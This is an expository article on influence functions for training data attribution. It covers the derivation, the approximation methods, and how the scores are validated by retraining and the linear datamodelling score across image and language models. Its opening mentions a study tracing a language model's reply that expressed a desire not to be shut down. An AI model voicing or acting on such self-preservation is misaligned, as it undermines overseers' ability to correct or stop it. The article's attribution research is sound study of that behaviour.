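# How well influence scores hold up on new datasets and training settings

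## Influence scores and how they are checked

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behavior to the training examples that caused it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a search for the training text behind a language model's reply expressing a desire not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the top-ranked passages shared strings of words with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

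The obvious way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changed. This takes a whole training run per example, which is too much computation for a large language model, so Anthropic computed an estimate instead. An *influence score* estimates how much a model's output would change if a given training example were removed or given a different weight. The output belongs to a *query*, the test example or behaviour whose causes one is looking for. An *attribution method* is any procedure that gives influence scores to training examples. Many of these methods derive from the *influence function*, a formula statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much one observation can change an estimate.

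### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the formula into deep learning. Their derivation starts with a model trained on $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$ when its parameters are $\theta$, and training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

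$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

If one example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the fitted parameters become $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, which minimise $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ cancels $z$'s term in the average, which is equivalent to deleting $z$. We can therefore estimate the effect of deleting $z$ from how $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ changes with $\varepsilon$.

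At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. Writing $\nabla$ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, this gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the new minimum lies only a short step $\Delta$ from the old one, so one can expand the equation to first order around $\hat\theta$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanishes, because $\hat\theta$ was itself a minimum. Products of $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ are small enough to drop. What remains is

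$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. The last step is the chain rule: a small move $\Delta$ changes the loss on a query $q$ by $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$. Putting in $\varepsilon=-1/n$ gives the predicted effect of deleting $z$:

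$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the query's loss would rise without $z$, so $z$ was helping. Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to $z$. Under their convention, a positive value marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

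A model with one parameter can illustrate the formula. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its loss on each number is half the squared distance between the parameter and that number. Training sets the parameter to the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the last number is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that deleting the 6 will change the parameter by −3/4. The true change is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. In this model the predicted change is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true one, so it is a quarter too small with four examples and almost exact with tens of thousands.

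The inverse Hessian matters because it accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. If moving the parameters in some direction would greatly increase the loss on other examples, $z$ can't have moved them far in that direction. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out for a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, though many were harmful.

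### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), that training has reached that point, and that the change in the data is small. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters fits these assumptions well enough, but neural networks generally don't.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains why influence scores can differ from the results of retraining. The loss of a network with more parameters than training examples has many lowest points, and which one training reaches depends on where it started. The formula describes only the surroundings of that point, but a fresh run may reach a different one. The loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse of the Hessian either doesn't exist or gives meaningless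 answers. The usual repair is *damping*, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian to make the inverse stable. Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. However, damping is mathematically the same as adding a penalty for moving away from $\hat\theta$, so the score then estimates the effect of retraining that has to stay close to the original parameters.

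People often stop training early, before reaching the minimum, to save computing time or to keep the model from overfitting. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$, which the derivation dropped, is then not zero. If someone deletes an example and continues training from there, part of the resulting change comes from the extra training.

The change is small for one example in 50,000 but not for a large group. Koh and Liang left open how to handle a whole subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital.

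The formula is also impractical to compute exactly for large models. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Practical implementations approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without forming the full Hessian.

### Gradient similarity, TRAK and unrolling

*Gradient similarity* leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which takes the dot product of the gradients at several checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), weights each product by the learning rate, and adds them up. Other versions first scale the gradients to equal length, because outlying examples with very large gradients otherwise look too influential.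 *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes this problem.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, compresses each gradient with a random projection, and applies a known influence formula for logistic regression to the result. It then averages over several models trained on random parts of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies TRAK as a variant of the influence function.

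*Unrolling* follows an example's effect through the recorded steps of one training run. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) starts with how leaving an example out changes the step that used it, then multiplies that change by $I-\eta H$ at each later step, where $\eta$ is that step's learning rate and $H$ is its Hessian. This needs neither a convex loss nor a finished training run, but it does need the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used only six checkpoints. Its method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each.

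### Leave-one-out retraining and the 2017 validation

An influence score predicts how much the loss on a query would change if one example were removed from the training data. The most direct test is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means training the model again without that example and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted one.

Koh and Liang first ran this check in a setting where the theory should hold. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and picked a test image that the model got wrong. For each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it, they retrained the model without that training image. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, and they report the same pattern for other test images. A random approximation of the inverse Hessian that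 takes less compute also worked well.

They then tried a case that breaks the assumptions, a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of the MNIST training set. They kept the network to 2,616 parameters because they had to retrain it so many times. It had not reached a minimum, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The loss also curved downwards in some directions, so they added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and trained for 30,000 more steps each time. The predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they fell exactly on a rising straight line.

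That is a good result for a network that violates the theory's assumptions, but it is narrow evidence. The network had only a third as many parameters as the logistic regression, and later tests on larger networks often found much worse agreement. The 100 images were selected using the scores, so the test couldn't reveal an influential image that the scores had missed. Each retraining also began from the already trained parameters, which favours a formula that describes the area around one solution. Someone who asks how the model would have turned out without an image may well mean retraining from scratch.

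### The linear datamodelling score

Leave-one-out retraining also has problems. Removing one example usually has such a small effect that the randomness of training can hide it. Pruthi and colleagues also point out that if the data contain two copies or near-copies of an image, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the pair matters a great deal.

Park and colleagues proposed the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS), a test that removes many examples at once. A model is trained on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, and its output on a query is measured. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of its examples' influence scores. The predicted and measured outputs are then compared using the *Spearman correlation*, which measures the agreement between two rankings from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The LDS is the average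 of this correlation over many queries.

In an invented example, an attribution method scores four training examples, A, B, C and D, for their influence on a model's output. The output is the model's confidence in the right answer to one query, and a positive score means that an example raises it. A scores 5, B scores 2, C scores 1 and D scores −3. Someone then trains models on five subsets, each containing two of the examples.

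| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Measured rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 5 | 2.1 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | 4 | 2.6 | 5 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| C, D | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

With $m$ subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is one minus six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by $m(m^2-1)$:

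$$1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times(25-1)}=1-\frac{24}{120}=0.8$$

The method got the broad order right and swapped two pairs of neighbours.

This calculation uses only the ranks, so the LDS misses some errors. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it at 0.8. So does subtracting 3 from every score, because each subset holds two examples and every sum falls by 6. But the subtraction makes the scores of B and C negative, so two examples that were scored as helpful are now scored as harmful. When subsets are equal in size, a high LDS is evidence about which examples matter more than others, but it can't confirm the sign or size of any single score.

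Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to the training data, but the LDS also tests them on large changes, since Park and colleagues used subsets containing only half the data. Adding up the scores assumes that examples don't interact, so that two near-copies together count for exactly twice as much as one. A method can fail the test because its individual scores are poor or because the effects don't add up.

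The test also takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets and trained five models on each to average out some of the randomness, a total of 500 training runs for one combination of network and dataset. They averaged the result over 2,000 queries. To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues also used 100 subsets and trained up to 100 models on each. Even then, some noise remains in the measured outputs and lowers the LDS.

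### Method transfer and score transfer

Because checking influence scores takes so many resources, most people who use them rely on a check that someone else ran in another setting. They can do this in two quite different ways.

*Method transfer* means that an attribution method shown to be accurate in one setting is also accurate when run afresh in another. Park and colleagues tested this for TRAK by computing new scores and retraining new sets of models for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), a larger classifier on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), and the language model BERT on a question-answering task. In every setting, TRAK gave a better trade-off between LDS and computation than the other methods they tried.

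*Score transfer* means that scores computed on one trained model also describe another. The second model might differ only in its random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. It might also be far larger. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of the largest one. On ImageNet, the largest model's own scores reached an LDS of 0.21. Scores from the smaller *proxy models*, which stand in for a model that takes more compute, never fell below 0.19, even when the proxy was 1,000 times smaller.

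Neither kind of transfer guarantees the other. The scores in the ImageNet experiment lost almost no accuracy when moved from small models to the large one, but they weren't very accurate to begin with. Conversely, a method could work well on every network it is applied to and still produce scores that hold for only one of them.

### What people use the scores for

How accurate influence scores need to be depends on what they are used for. Finding bad data can tolerate some errors, because a person looks at each suspect example and a wrong score wastes only a little time. Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not, then ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss. Someone checking the emails in that order would find the flipped labels sooner than by starting with the highest losses or by picking at random.

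Accurate scores matter more when selecting training data, because the scores determine what the model learns from. Deng and colleagues describe a project called DsDm that computed scores on a language model with 125 million parameters and used them to choose data for models with up to 1.3 billion. This approach relies on the small model's scores carrying over to the larger models.

People also use the scores to explain odd behaviour. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmissions on data that included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the four children in the training data were scored as 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

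Paying contributors is the most demanding use of influence scores, because a payment depends on the size of each score as well as its rank. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists credit and compensation for rights holders among the applications of attribution. Suppose the owners of A, B, C and D share a sum in proportion to their positive scores. Under the original scores, A gets five eighths of the money, B a quarter and C an eighth. After subtracting 3 from every score, A gets all of it, although the LDS is 0.8 in both cases.

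## Deeper networks and other image datasets

Koh and Liang's convolutional network was far smaller than many image classifiers of the time, which had millions of parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi ran the same kind of test on a series of larger networks and datasets, and the influence function often failed it. Their paper began a debate about whether the scores or the test were at fault.

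### Iris, with the exact Hessian

Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements of each. A network for this task can be so small that one can compute and invert its exact Hessian, which rules out Hessian approximation as a source of error. They trained each network for 60,000 steps and used the test flower with the highest loss as the query. For each training flower in the top sixth of influence scores, they removed that flower alone and trained the finished network for another 7,500 steps. They judged the scores by the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the query's loss.

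For a network with one hidden layer of five units, this correlation was 0.97 when training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. Without weight decay it was 0.508. The Hessian then had no inverse, so the formula needed damping of 0.001. The two results therefore differ in the formula as well as in the training.

The correlation was lower in bigger networks. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, considerably so by the eighth layer. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to curvature. The influence function uses only the slope and curvature of the loss at one point, so it can quickly become inaccurate if the loss bends sharply nearby. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the sharpest curvature, grew as they added layers. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 made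 the loss much less curved and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

### Larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

They next reran Koh and Liang's experiment on a tenth of MNIST, with a network of about the same size. When they trained with weight decay, they confirmed the good correlations for the 100 highest-scored training images. Without weight decay, the correlations were poor for every query.

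On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, they added larger networks, including LeNet (an early digit reader with 44,000 parameters), VGG13 (13 layers) and ResNet50 (50 layers). For these they used a random approximation of the inverse Hessian. They tested each network on two queries, the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each query, they removed the 40 highest-scored training images in turn, each time continuing training for 6% of the original number of steps. They did not test the small network on CIFAR-10 because it classified those images too poorly. The Spearman correlations for four of the networks were as follows:

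| Dataset | Network | High-loss query, weight decay | Median-loss query, weight decay | High-loss query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| MNIST | VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

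On MNIST, the correlation for the high-loss query falls from 0.87 for the small network to 0.22 for ResNet50. With only 40 images, chance alone can easily produce correlations up to about 0.3, so the ResNet50 scores may contain no information about which images mattered more. Depth may not be the cause of the drop, because the networks also differ in width, number of parameters and design.

A harder dataset didn't always make influence scores less reliable. VGG13 reached 0.63 on CIFAR-10's photographs, compared with 0.44 on MNIST's digits. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because a network of a given depth needs more of its parameters to fit CIFAR-10, which leaves it less spare capacity.

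### Where weight decay helped

Weight decay seems to help with LeNet, as the Iris results suggested it would. It raised the high-loss correlation from 0.12 to 0.51 on MNIST and from 0.09 to 0.69 on CIFAR-10. But for two deeper networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation was lower with weight decay, at 0.63 rather than 0.73 for VGG13 and 0.42 rather than 0.69 for ResNet18.

These differences don't establish that weight decay did harm, because with 40 images, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, which includes 0.73. But weight decay didn't bring the large gain that the results for Iris and LeNet suggested, so the remedy failed to carry over to another network.

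The right amount of weight decay also seems to vary. Basu and colleagues used 0.001 for every network in the table. In the small MNIST network, the correlations began to fall once weight decay exceeded 0.01, whereas in their deeper network the correlations were still improving between 0.03 and 0.075. They suggest that each architecture may need its own setting.

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, explained why the scores are inaccurate when the penalty is too weak. They analysed networks with one very wide hidden layer, trained on squared error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the initial parameters. Such a network makes almost the same predictions as kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. For kernel regression, one can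 calculate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining.

Let $r_q$ be the model's error on the query, and let $\alpha_i$ be the weight that training example $i$ has in the prediction for that query. Let $r_i$ be the model's error on example $i$ after training on it, and $r_{-i}$ its error on the same example after training without it. Then

$$\text{actual change in loss}\approx\alpha_i\,r_q\,r_{-i},\qquad\text{influence function}\approx\alpha_i\,r_q\,r_i$$

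The two expressions differ only in the last factor. A large network with a weak penalty fits its training data almost perfectly, so $r_i$ is close to zero even for an example that the network would get badly wrong if it hadn't trained on it. The influence function therefore underestimates the effect of deleting that example. Apart from a small correction, the relative error is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}$$

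where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1, a penalty of 9 allows the error to be as low as 10%, while a penalty of 0.1 forces it to be at least 91%. Zhang and Zhang compared this bound with the actual errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for penalties from 1/16 to 16, and it tracked them well.

The one-parameter model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6 has the same shortfall. Its error on the 6 is 3 if the 6 is in the training data and 4 if it isn't, but the formula predicts only three quarters of that increase.

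If every score were too small by the same proportion, the Spearman correlation would stay at 1. But Zhang and Zhang also found that the error tends to be larger for training examples with few others like them. This shrinks the scores of unusual examples more than those of common ones, which changes the ranking and makes the scores less useful for finding unusual examples.

Their analysis fits the drop from 0.97 to 0.508 on Iris. But it covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer and squared error, and it doesn't explain why VGG13 did so well on CIFAR-10 without weight decay.

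### High-scored examples and high-loss queries

The correlations above come from only the highest-scored training examples. On the small MNIST dataset, Basu and colleagues also tested 100 images from around the 30th percentile of scores, and the correlations fell sharply, even with weight decay.

That doesn't have to mean that the scores for these images contain larger errors. Suppose each score equals the true effect plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1, and the true effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The Pearson correlation between scores and true effects is then

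$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

This is 0.98 for a group of examples with widely spread effects, say $\sigma=5$, but 0.45 for a group with nearly equal effects, say $\sigma=0.5$, although the errors are just as large. Basu and colleagues note that the scores around the 30th percentile were indeed less spread out than those at the top.

Ranking ordinary examples correctly matters when selecting training data by score, because most of the decisions concern those examples. It also matters for the LDS, which adds up the scores of half the dataset, but not for finding a few influential images to look at. Bae et al. (2022) removed training images at random instead of taking the highest-scored ones. For LeNet on a tenth of MNIST, they got a Spearman correlation of 0.25 when they continued training from the finished network.

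The choice of query also made a large difference. In the small MNIST network with weight decay, the correlation for the highest-scored images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries, even with the same network, training data and attribution method. In the table, switching from the high-loss query to the median-loss one lowered LeNet's correlation on MNIST from 0.51 to 0.29 and its Pearson correlation from 0.83 to 0.28. The switch made no difference for VGG13 on CIFAR-10.

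Basu and colleagues don't settle on a reason. A likely one is that a network's loss on an image has almost no gradient when the network is confident and right. Deleting any single training image then barely changes that loss, and random variation between retraining runs hides the change. A test on the worst-predicted image measures how well the scores explain mistakes, so it may be misleading about typical predictions.

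Testing several queries is fairer than testing only one. With eight queries spread over four levels of loss, the Spearman correlation was 0.78 for the small MNIST network. In a similar test, it was 0.11 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

That low figure for CIFAR-100 was typical. Basu and colleagues trained ResNet18 from several starting points, with weight decay of 0.0005, and used three queries with the highest losses and two near the median. The correlations were much poorer than on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their explanation for the better results on CIFAR-10, spare capacity, doesn't obviously account for the poor results on CIFAR-100, because the two datasets have the same number of training images.

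For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters on 1.2 million images. They picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster, and took the 50 highest-scored training images for each. After removing an image, they trained for two more epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training. Both the Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15.

They doubted that the retraining could measure the effect of one image in 1.2 million, so they also trained for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The large fall must belong to the kit fox, because the gila monster's loss started at only 0.081. A shift that was the same in every retraining wouldn't affect the correlation, but they also saw high variability between the retrained models. The ImageNet result mainly shows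 that this test was too noisy to check the scores, so it is poor evidence that they were wrong.

They suggest removing groups of images instead, which should have effects large enough to measure. In their first attempts with ResNet18, the correlations were low across different group sizes, ranging from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. Noise is a less convincing explanation for these results, although removing a large group also violates the assumption that the change in the data is small.

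Looking at the top-ranked images would not have exposed the problem. For the kit fox, those images included red wolves, basenjis and dingoes, which look like sensible influences, along with a common iguana and an African elephant.

### The 2023 repeat

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, because a network's random starting parameters can affect the result. They ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain, and found that neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the correlation. They attribute their disagreement with Basu and colleagues to statistical rigour, since the earlier paper reported no statistical tests.

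The original numbers could partly reflect chance. A sixth of the Iris dataset is at most 25 flowers, and with that many, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

But Epifano and colleagues also changed the experiment when they repeated it. They removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues had removed those with the highest scores. They also computed the scores from the last layer's parameters alone and retrained only that layer. In an ordinary classifier, training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression on the features from the earlier layers, so the loss is convex regardless of depth. The influence function should work well under those conditions, so it isn't surprising that depth did little harm. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of depth when the whole network is retrained.

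Regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) helped again on Iris. The most accurate scores came from Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of just one.

On larger networks and datasets, Epifano and colleagues found the same sharp fall in correlation as Basu and colleagues. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using regularisation throughout and ten repetitions. The query was the test image with the highest loss, and this time they removed the 40 training images with the largest scores. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the Bayesian networks no longer had an advantage.

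Epifano and colleagues describe this as agreeing with the earlier study, but their results are worse. In almost the same test on CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 for LeNet and 0.63 for VGG13. Using last-layer scores may explain some of the difference. Even so, a second team reproduced the discouraging results for larger networks but not the most encouraging ones.

### Whether the test causes the failures

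Epifano and colleagues argue that the way researchers check the scores may cause the apparent fragility. They object to the Spearman correlation because it ignores the size of the changes. It is about 0.85 for two of their example networks. For the first, trained on Iris, the predicted changes match the actual ones apart from their scale. For the second, a small network trained on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes are very different. This is a weakness of the measure, but in the MNIST example it makes bad scores look good, so it can't explain why the correlations for large networks are so low.

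Their objection to the retraining is stronger. They tracked the query's loss while they continued training after a deletion. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the network had left the minimum it was in. Part of the measured change would then be unrelated to the missing image, and even perfect predictions of the deletion's effect would correlate poorly with it. The ImageNet run without a deletion supports this, since the loss on one query still changed a great deal.

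They also point out that a single example matters less in a larger dataset. The change in weight, $1/n$, is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST. They suggest that the influence function may be too coarse to predict such small effects. But the derivation suggests that small effects should be easier to predict with the formula, because the terms it drops shrink faster than the ones it keeps as the change in weight gets smaller. Small effects are harder to measure, however.

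A low correlation on a large network could therefore come from bad scores, noisy measurements, or both. Epifano and colleagues reasonably conclude that they have no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate, but their tests provide no evidence of accuracy either. Anyone using the scores on a large classifier needs another reason to trust them.

### Later tests of depth and width

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, avoided much of the noise by using the LDS. Their dataset had only 1,797 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so they could retrain about 5,000 times for each setting. They drew 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data, and trained on each subset with 50 random seeds.

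The LDS fell as Hong and colleagues increased network depth from one layer to four and then eight. It fell with the exact Hessian as well as with four approximations, so poor approximations can't be the whole reason. Unfinished training may also contribute, because every network in the depth comparison trained for 100 epochs and the deeper ones may have been further from a minimum at that point. When they varied the training time of an eight-layer network, the LDS rose with longer training before levelling off.

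Width mattered much less, as widening a single hidden layer from 32 to 128 units changed the LDS only a little. Bae and colleagues found that widening a network trained on a tenth of MNIST reduced one source of error, because wider networks behave more like linear models.

Zhang and Zhang tested much wider networks, with hidden layers of 10,000 to 80,000 units. They trained on 5,000 images from two classes, either 7s and 9s from MNIST or cars and planes from CIFAR-10, and used their kernel method to predict the effects of deleting images. For the 40 most influential images, the Spearman correlation between predicted effects and those measured by retraining rose with width, from 0.93 to 0.97 on MNIST and from 0.86 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Their method was not the standard influence function, so these results don't show that the standard one is accurate at such widths. But they do show that great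 width alone doesn't make the effects of deletions unpredictable. Among all these experiments, only the Iris runs of Basu and colleagues found clear harm from width, and that claim no longer looks sound.

There is better evidence that depth makes influence scores less accurate. Basu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both found this effect, using very different tests. The 2023 repeat found no effect, but that is weak counterevidence because only the last layer could change. Bae and colleagues' finding of no strong relationship between depth and any of the sources of error they measured is harder to dismiss. However, they measured how far apart the networks' outputs were, and a small average distance doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of training examples. All these controlled comparisons of depth used small fully connected networks, so we can't tell from them how much of ResNet50's failure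 on MNIST comes from its 50 layers.

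## What the retraining test compares

A correlation can also be low because influence scores and retraining measure different things. In 2022, Bae and colleagues tested this by comparing influence scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining. The Spearman correlation was 0.99 for a logistic regression but only 0.04 for a small neural network. When they compared the network's scores with a quantity they had defined to match what the influence formula calculates, the correlation was 0.92. They concluded that the scores accurately estimate this quantity rather than the effect of retraining.

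### From retraining to the influence function

Bae and colleagues turned leave-one-out retraining into the influence function in five steps and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each step. They began with *cold-start* retraining, which trains the model again from its original random parameters with one example left out.

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the results of cold-start retraining and *warm-start* retraining, which continues from the trained model. The two can give very different results. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples. It outputs $a$ on the first example, where the correct output is 1, and $a+b$ on the second, where the correct output is 3. Training from zero gives $a=1$ and $b=2$. If we delete the second example and retrain from zero, $b$ stays at zero, and the model outputs 1 on the deleted example. If we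 continue from the trained model instead, it already fits the remaining example, so the parameters don't change and the output on the deleted example stays at 3.

The *proximity gap* comes from the penalty that damping adds, which ordinary warm-start retraining doesn't have.

The *non-convergence gap* appears when the original training stopped before reaching a minimum. Suppose the one-parameter model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6 stopped at 2.5. If we delete the 6 and train to the end, the parameter settles at 2, a change of −0.5. With all four numbers it would have settled at 3, so the extra training accounts for +0.5 of the change and the deletion for −1. The influence function, calculated at 2.5, predicts −0.875, which is closer to the effect of the deletion than to the total change.

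The last two steps add the *linearisation error* and the *solver error*. The first comes from ignoring how slopes and curvature change as the parameters move, and the second from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. Bae and colleagues count only these two as errors, because each earlier gap is a difference between two quantities that someone could reasonably want to know.

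The retraining test deleted 20 random examples from each model's training set, one at a time. The table gives the average distance between outputs on the training data. Output scales differ between models, so distances can only be compared within a row. The transformer is a two-layer language model trained on a small collection of text, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

| Model and dataset | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
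|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

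The gaps are much larger than the errors in almost every case. One exception is AlexNet's proximity gap, which is smaller than its solver error. In the transformer, the errors are no longer negligible, but every gap is still at least six times as large.

Correlations are better evidence of the influence function's accuracy than these distances, which overstate it. Penalties keep the quantities compared in the linearisation and solver steps close to the trained model, so the distances between them are bound to be small.

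### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues use the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF) instead of retraining. It is the change in the model when one example's loss gets a different weight, while penalties keep the outputs and parameters close to their current values.

Let $\theta_s$ be the present parameters, whether or not training has finished. Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the model's output on training example $i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss as a function of that output. Giving example $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ leads to the parameters

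$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping and $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*:

$$D_i(\theta)=\ell_i(f_i(\theta))-\ell_i(f_i(\theta_s))-\nabla\ell_i(f_i(\theta_s))^\top\big(f_i(\theta)-f_i(\theta_s)\big)$$

$D_i$ is the height of the loss at the new output above the tangent at the present output. If the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the new and present outputs and doesn't depend on the correct label. The model is in effect trained to match its own present outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are, $D_i$ is never negative and is zero at the present parameters $\theta_s$. These parameters are therefore optimal when $\varepsilon=0$, even if training stopped early.

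The influence function follows from a small move $\Delta=\theta-\theta_s$. The output on example $i$ changes by about $J_i\Delta$, where $J_i$ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Since $D_i$ and its slope are both zero at $\theta_s$, the first term that matters is quadratic:

$$D_i(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top J_i^\top H_iJ_i\,\Delta$$

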